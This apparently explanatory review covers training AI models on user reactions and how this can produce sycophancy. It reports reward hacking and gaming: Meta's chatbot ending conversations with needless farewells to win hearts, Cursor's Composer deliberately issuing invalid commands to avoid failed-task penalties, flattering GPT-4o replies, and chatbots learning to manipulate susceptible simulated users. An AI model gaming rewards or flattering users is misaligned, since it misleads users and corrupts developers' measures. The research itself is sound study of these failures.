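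In a paired comparison, both replies follow the same conversation, so the conversation alone can't explain why one was preferred. Reactions to single replies lack this control. One reply may have a heart because a cheerful user was saying goodnight, while another has none because the user was busy fixing a spreadsheet. A reward model can reduce its loss by detecting cheerful users, without learning which reply would have been better for either user.

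Han and colleagues tested how much the lack of pairs matters. They took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than one trained on the pairs. But every label came from an annotator who had been asked to compare two replies, so the test doesn't show what happens when users react for their own reasons and most don't react at all.

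Annotators' choices are noisy too. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging. The reward models agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, and with the annotators' unanimous choices about 71% to 73% of the time.

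### Preference pairs from Reddit scores

Researchers who had no chatbot users of their own could use public votes instead. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how Anthropic trained its reward models on data from Reddit and Stack Exchange before training them on other data. For Reddit, the researchers paired comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better.

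Early comments have more time to collect votes, so one comment may have more votes than another only because it was posted sooner. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums on Reddit, found that earlier comments tended to receive more upvotes even though the earliest ones were of lower quality.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, controls for this. It counts comment A as preferred to comment B only if A was written later but has a higher score. One line of the documentation reverses this rule, but the introduction and the description of the data fields both give it as stated here. The pairs come from 18 question-and-answer forums on topics from baking to legal advice. Each post needed a score of at least 10 and each comment a score of at least 2, and the dataset uses at most 50 comments per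 post so that a few busy posts don't dominate.

Under the timing rule, the first comment on a post can never be the preferred one, because there is no earlier comment for it to beat. If first comments tend to be short, a reward model could learn to give short answers low scores, even when they are helpful.

A reward model trained partly on these pairs chose the preferred comment in 72.8% of test cases. The dataset's creators warn that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual. They also warn that voters could see earlier votes, so the scores may reflect herding. Researchers still use the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, uses it to test training methods.

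### Meta's heart-reaction experiment

About 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot get a heart, so a random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues instead built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. The higher share of hearts raises every predicted probability, but shouldn't by itself change which replies score higher.

The researchers read through the hearted messages and found three common types: encouraging replies, replies that closed a conversation warmly, and factual answers that seemed correct. The reward model learned the first two much better than the third. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

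It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data for safety helped only slightly. Written feedback has a similar problem. *WildReward* (2026), which looks for feedback in users' follow-up messages, reports cases where a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request and the user complained.

The reward model was nevertheless good at predicting hearts. Han and colleagues used it to score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the result does not show that the scores stay accurate once a language model is trained to raise them.

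The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements, but they weighted predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies at a time and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
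|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 37%, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the smaller rise is 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the same user may send many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the evidence for the smaller rise is rather weak.

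The reward model had predicted larger gains. Its average score rose by 18% for the version with the smaller weight and by 33% for the version with the larger weight, while the actual rises were 9.7% and 28%. This gap would arise if the chatbots had partly learned to exploit the reward model's errors, though chance could explain some of it.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. The differences between scores are more meaningful because they imply win rates. The first version scores 0.25 higher than the third, which implies that it would win about 56% of comparisons between the two (σ(0.25) = 0.56). It scores 0.07 higher than the second, which implies a win rate of about 52%. The loss is real but moderate, at least as measured by the helpfulness reward model.

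The most visible change was in tone, with the chatbot becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the version with the largest weight began ending conversations for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye every time. Han and colleagues report that it also learned to write repetitive closing lines, such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

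This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. Users probably gave hearts to farewells because they were already leaving on good terms. The reward model learned that farewells and hearts go together, and the chatbot acted as if farewells caused the hearts.

### Hearts, retention and benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with retention, which the researchers defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. A similar increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many prompts the user sent on the first day and how often they generated images, among other things.

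An 8% rise in the odds of returning is modest. It would raise a 30% return rate to about 31.6%. The figure also comes from comparing different users, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. Persuading the same person to leave another heart might not change their chance of returning.

In the live test, the rate of hearts rose by only 0.028 percentage points, which is too little to matter much even if hearts did cause people to return. At 8% higher odds of returning for every 10 points, that rise would increase the odds by about 0.02%. The paper doesn't report whether users of the tuned chatbots were more likely to return.

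Retention is a better sign of benefit when people can judge whether the product helped them. Someone who returns to a chatbot because it fixed their spreadsheet has probably benefited. The benefit is less clear when someone returns for companionship, which is similar to the kinds of conversation where heart reactions increased most.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the model tried to form a relationship with the user. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Yet participants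 who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They did not rate these versions as more helpful, and their psychological and social health showed no discernible benefit from the four weeks of conversations.

People can therefore want to return to something they enjoy less than they did at first. The trial asked participants to keep talking to the model, so it measured their intentions more than their free choices. Observational studies cover ordinary use but can't establish cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. However, people whose social lives were already getting worse may have kept using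 the app for that reason.

A long conversation is also a doubtful sign that the user benefited. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation tended to be more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. A reward based on whether users continue talking would favour such messages.

### When the reward model cannot see the motive

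Suppose a warm reply earns hearts from 0.3% of users and an accurate reply earns them from 0.1%. A reward model trained with cross-entropy will learn this difference in log-odds:

ln(0.003 / 0.997) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 1.1

Here, a gap of 1.1 means that three users in a thousand left a heart on the warm reply, compared with one in a thousand on the other. The same gap between two annotated replies would mean that annotators preferred the first one 75% of the time. The gap is the same whether the users who left hearts found the warm reply more useful, were saying goodbye or pressed the heart out of habit.

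The following invented figures would produce exactly these rates:

| Users' situation | Share of users | Hearts for the warm reply | Hearts for the accurate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a conversation | 10% | 2.55% | 0.1% |
| Looking for information | 90% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| All users | 100% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Nine in ten users are looking for information, and they are twice as likely to give a heart to the accurate reply as to the warm one. The warm reply still gets three times as many hearts overall, because the few users who are ending a conversation react much more often. A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups learns only that the warm reply gets more hearts overall.

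*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this kind of problem for paired comparisons. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what standard they were applying or what mood they were in. A user's motive is hidden context whenever the conversation doesn't reveal it.

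Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are slightly annoyed by the information and lose 1 unit of value, while 20% need it and gain 20. On average, including it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user. But a comparison records only which reply a user preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Since 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, the reward model gives the higher score to a reply that omits it.

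With more than two replies, the result can differ even from a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose users have the following preferences among an accurate reply, a warm one and a joke:

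- 55% want information and rank them accurate, warm, joke.
- 45% want comfort and rank them warm, joke, accurate.

A majority of 55% prefers the accurate reply to the warm one, and the same share prefers it to the joke. The warm reply beats the accurate one 45% of the time and the joke 100% of the time, an average of 72.5%. The reward model ranks the warm reply first because its average is higher. If the developer had left the joke out of the data, the model would have ranked the accurate reply first.

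If the effects of hidden context are random and follow the same distribution for every reply, the reward model generally still ranks replies by their average value to users. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the average values in every case from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

They demonstrated the effect with a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements gave the higher score to the harmful answer 3.7% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of judgement, without labels to distinguish them, did so 25.1% of the time.

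The theorem is about comparisons, so it does not apply directly to Meta's hearts. Cross-entropy training averages over hidden motives in a simpler way:

P(heart | reply) = Σ P(motive) × P(heart | reply, motive)

This gives the most influence to motives that are common or that make people react often. Meta's reward model could also infer some motives, since it saw up to ten turns of conversation and could presumably recognise a user who was saying goodbye. Han and colleagues found that needless farewells were most common when the prompt was unclear. One would expect the problem to be worst for such prompts, because they contain the least information about what the user wants.

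### Meta's later use of reactions

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters between January 2024 and September 2025, were more cautious about using reactions as a reward. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. They concluded that these prediction models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, the stage in which the language model learns to raise its reward.

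One reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer without having reacted to the clarifying question that led to it, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could score a reply by recognising the activity. It also relied too heavily on whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

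Meta therefore used annotators' comparisons as the main reward. It also used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation to help choose which replies to train on. This limits the damage because the language model is not trained directly to maximize those predicted scores.

Annotators' comparisons did not prevent over-optimisation either. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred the twelfth version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. Another, trained on internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. The company's goal throughout was engagement, so these precautions protected it from misjudging what would keep people chatting rather than what would benefit them.

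### Accepted and rejected code

Feedback on coding assistants is more plentiful than hearts. When an assistant suggests code, the programmer either accepts it, usually by pressing Tab, or keeps typing, which counts as a rejection. Giving this feedback takes no extra step, so the data include nearly every suggestion shown.

Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Twenty-one programmers looked back at their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at the time of each suggestion (1,096 in total), such as thinking about their code or checking the suggestion. A model given only the code and the suggestion predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time. Adding the programmers' labels raised this to 84%. What the programmer was doing is hidden context in the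 sense that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

Mozannar and colleagues also warn that choosing code suggestions by how likely programmers are to accept them can lower the quality of the suggestions. This method can favour a short fragment over a complete piece of code, perhaps because the fragment is easier to check and less likely to contain something the programmer doesn't want.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on acceptances. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

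0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and other factors. Cursor's system handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want, which is useful, but these figures don't show that the accepted code was better.

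A programmer may accept code and delete it ten minutes later. Cursor also measures what happens after edits by Composer, its model for larger tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' responses made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Keeping code is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, though programmers can also keep code that has a hidden bug.

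Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Meta's chatbots had instead learned to ask fewer questions. Users may not have wanted either change, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

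Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulations, because people trying to get work done will notice it. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. That is true, but the main difficulty is finding a reward that captures what users want. Real users are also more likely to notice a broken command than a chatbot that is slightly too flattering.

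GitHub has used acceptance more indirectly. It trained a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit through reinforcement learning, with another AI model grading suggestions against written criteria. It then decided which version to release based on live acceptance rates, how often people hid suggestions, and how quickly suggestions appeared. GitHub does not directly train the model to maximize acceptances, but choosing among dozens of candidates by acceptance rate still somewhat favors versions whose suggestions people accept.

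Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained its AI models on data from individual Copilot users who have not opted out, as it announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub says the data may include suggestions that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub does not specify whether it uses acceptances as a reward or trains the model to imitate the accepted code.

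## What optimising for user approval does to AI assistants

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

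### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the April update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

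OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if no part of the reward asks for flattery. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main reward and a thumbs reward, with these invented scores:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
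|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main reward is higher for the candid reply than for the flattering one. The candid reply wins overall when thumbs ratings have a weight of 20%, but at 40% they outweigh the main reward and the flattering reply wins.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and usage with those for the existing version. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company gave the favourable numbers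 more weight than a few testers' impressions and released the model.

The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, flattery raises both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they didn't share this weakness.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

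It is uncertain how much of this the thumbs reward caused. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have caused the shift. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, simply blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Neither statement compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much difference the reward made.

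Memory plausibly contributes to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) later tested 14 models on messages containing claims that the models should have corrected or questioned. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message made the models about 7 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately.

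### Ratings of conversations with Claude

OpenAI did not publish the ratings that the sycophantic replies received. There is more detail about Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a person's own judgement:

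- **Beliefs.** Claude confirms a user's far-fetched suspicion that the government is watching them.
- **Values.** A user asks Claude to decide whether their partner is a bad person, and accepts the verdict.
- **Actions.** Claude writes a message ending a relationship, and the user sends it unchanged.

An AI model graded each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential.

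Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across all topics, which suggests that the difference doesn't only reflect the mix of topics. That mix could affect the ratings because programmers rarely ask Claude about their relationships and may complain a lot about faulty code.

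The results were more mixed when the conversation contained signs that distortion had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief. Most of them still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain.

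The low approval among people who regretted their actions is partly due to the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one way to identify these cases. Someone who sent a message, regretted it and never told Claude would not have counted. The high approval among people with false beliefs is more informative, because users can only give a thumbs-down for a harm they have noticed, and those who have come to believe something false usually don't realise it.

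Sharma and colleagues also don't know how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. Upset users may be grateful for almost any sympathetic reply, including a more careful one. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users. Anthropic warns that people are more likely to rate conversations they find especially good or bad. Pressing thumbs up or down also sends the company the whole conversation, which may discourage people from rating their most private ones.

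The researchers then tested whether one of Anthropic's own preference models (also called reward models) would encourage such replies. They created 360 prompts that tended to elicit them, such as requests to validate a dubious claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these candidates. If the model had favoured replies that undermine the user's judgement, such replies would have been picked more often as the sets grew, but their share did not change substantially.

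This preference model did not strongly encourage the problem, but it did not prevent it either. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, not to predict thumbs ratings, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a chatbot on those ratings. The AI model that judged the replies was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

### How people rate flattering answers

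Randomly assigning people to receive agreement or criticism can supply the missing counterfactual. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the poster's behaviour. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

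The table shows how much endorsement changed participants' average answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying supposed author | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
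| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and said they were more likely to return to it, although it left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

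The endorsement raised the reply's quality rating, but the reply's warmth had no significant effect. A developer therefore could not remove the incentive just by making the chatbot less gushing. By contrast, when Meta trained its chatbot to earn hearts, the chatbot mostly changed its tone.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval. In the live chat, some participants may also have been right about their conflict, in which case they had good reason to prefer the reply that supported them. This is less of a problem for the imagined dilemmas, where other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

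Everyone in the experiments gave a rating, so the results avoid the selection bias in thumbs ratings, which come only from people who choose to press a button. This also means the results can't show how many people would have pressed one. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale might produce many more thumbs-up or hardly any more.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The experiments suggest that whether this helps depends on how a company measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, a sycophantic model may still do well. Giving users more time to think would not necessarily help either, as it might with an impulsive click. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and users can't easily consider what a reply leaves out.

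### Whether preference data favour agreement

The explanation that assistants are sycophantic because developers train them on approval combines three claims, some better supported than others: that approval data are biased towards agreement, that training amplifies the bias, and that this is the main cause of sycophancy.

The experiments show that people can prefer an endorsement they don't deserve. In real training data, the size of the bias also depends on what users ask and which replies they compare. A good assistant should agree with users who are right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore had an AI model judge how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They checked 299 of the model's judgements about whether a reply agreed inappropriately, and 92% matched the majority view of human labellers.

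They applied this method to three public datasets. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users who compare two replies, usually from different models. HH-RLHF contains choices that crowdworkers made for Anthropic, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last column of the table covers only moral or interpersonal claims judged invalid. It shows the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

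| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. Some of this preference was appropriate, because they also favoured agreement with valid factual claims. But the gap was largest when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the kind of situation Cheng and colleagues also studied. The overall gap on Chatbot Arena rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

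Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak, which counts against the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This is fair as a statement about averages, but the bias among real users was considerable when they asked whether they had wronged someone. A chatbot that is sycophantic mainly on that subject could still do harm.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that if raters prefer replies that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when they also wrote the prompt, because they hold whatever misconception it contains. Live users would then show more bias than annotators, since nearly every thumbs-up in a chatbot comes from the person who wrote the prompt. The large gap on Chatbot Arena for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the slightly larger overall gap among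 the HH-RLHF crowdworkers does not. The datasets also differ in too many other ways to test it.

### How training can amplify a small bias

Shapira and colleagues also analyse mathematically what training does with a biased reward. With the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the ideal result is

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how strongly training pursues the reward. If a user has stated a false belief, and all the agreeing replies have one reward and all the correcting replies another, this becomes

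new odds of agreeing = original odds × e^(β × gap)

where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

Suppose the model initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and annotators choose the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the two replies is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 5, the model will agree about 41% of the time. With β = 10, it will agree about 65% of the time, which is higher than the 55% rate at which annotators chose agreement.

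The same mechanism can reduce sycophancy. If annotators chose the agreeing reply in only 45% of comparisons, training with β = 5 would lower the rate of agreement from 20% to about 8%. The effect also depends on the original model. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the 55% preference would raise this to just under 3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake or replies that correct it. They added wrong suggestions to factual questions, such as a user saying "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that accepted the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and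 fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on which prompts are common and how large the gaps are. A model trained with human feedback was more sycophantic than the version before that training, which fits the amplification theory, but this is only one comparison.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from AI models playing the part of users. Even when only 2% of these simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. The simulations showed what training on such ratings could do, but not how often real people would give them.

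### Where sycophancy begins

A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), and then to favour some replies over others (preference training). If optimising for approval is the main cause of sycophancy, most of the increase should occur during preference training. Researchers can check this when a developer publishes a version of the model from each stage.

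Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, November 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. Their three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it agrees with an opinion the user has stated, and how often it validates users or avoids challenging them when giving advice. The table shows the scores at each stage.

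| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validating the user in advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, noting that the models had at least 92% of their later score before preference training. That figure somewhat overstates the point for opinions, where a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time. Counting only agreement above 50%, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its later level before preference training (34.8 of 42 points).

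The researchers also looked for sycophancy in the training data. In each model, they identified a pattern of activity that goes with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. Fine-tuning examples activated it about as strongly as preference examples, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them, so most of the sycophantic text was in the fine-tuning data. But an example's influence also depends on how the model learns from it. In preference training, the difference between the chosen and rejected replies matters most, and in all three models the chosen replies were more sycophantic by this measure.

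An earlier paper, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo 3. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues measured how often the same model abandoned its answers to maths and medical questions under a series of increasingly forceful objections, and found a rise of only 3.3 points. On that test, the model already gave in about 60% of the time before preference training. Which training stage appears responsible can therefore depend on the test used.

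*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they measure two different behaviours. The first is giving weight to an answer that the user suggests before the model has given its own. All four pre-trained models in the main experiments already did this, and a professor's suggestions influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. The second is abandoning an answer after the user objects to it. When the user wrote only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, but the released chat models abandoned over half of the answers they had held least firmly.

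This second behaviour does come from later training, but not necessarily from preferences. Tülu 3 gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made it give in less. OLMo 2 gave in more at every stage. These results support Yang and colleagues' view that supervised fine-tuning matters, but not their view that pre-training does, at least for giving in to a bare objection. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

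### Whether the findings apply to user reactions

In at least two of the three pipelines that Yang and colleagues examined, the preference data did not come from users. Those pipelines therefore can't show that users are not responsible, which the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. According to Blank and colleagues, nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs involved no judgement of individual replies. For these pairs, the developers labelled the reply of a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than that of a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The AI model GPT-4.1 judged almost all the other pairs, and a GPT model also judged the replies for Tülu 3's preference data.

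These pipelines therefore can't show what happens when a developer rewards thumbs-up from live users, but they do show that preference training can increase sycophancy even when nobody has rewarded flattery. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 only on pairs of replies from these two models, with the larger model's replies labelled as better, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, it gave in 0.6% of the time. The full dataset contained no obvious examples of a model caving in, and filtering out suspicious examples had little effect. The tendency seems to have passed to OLMo 3 through many small differences between ordinary replies.

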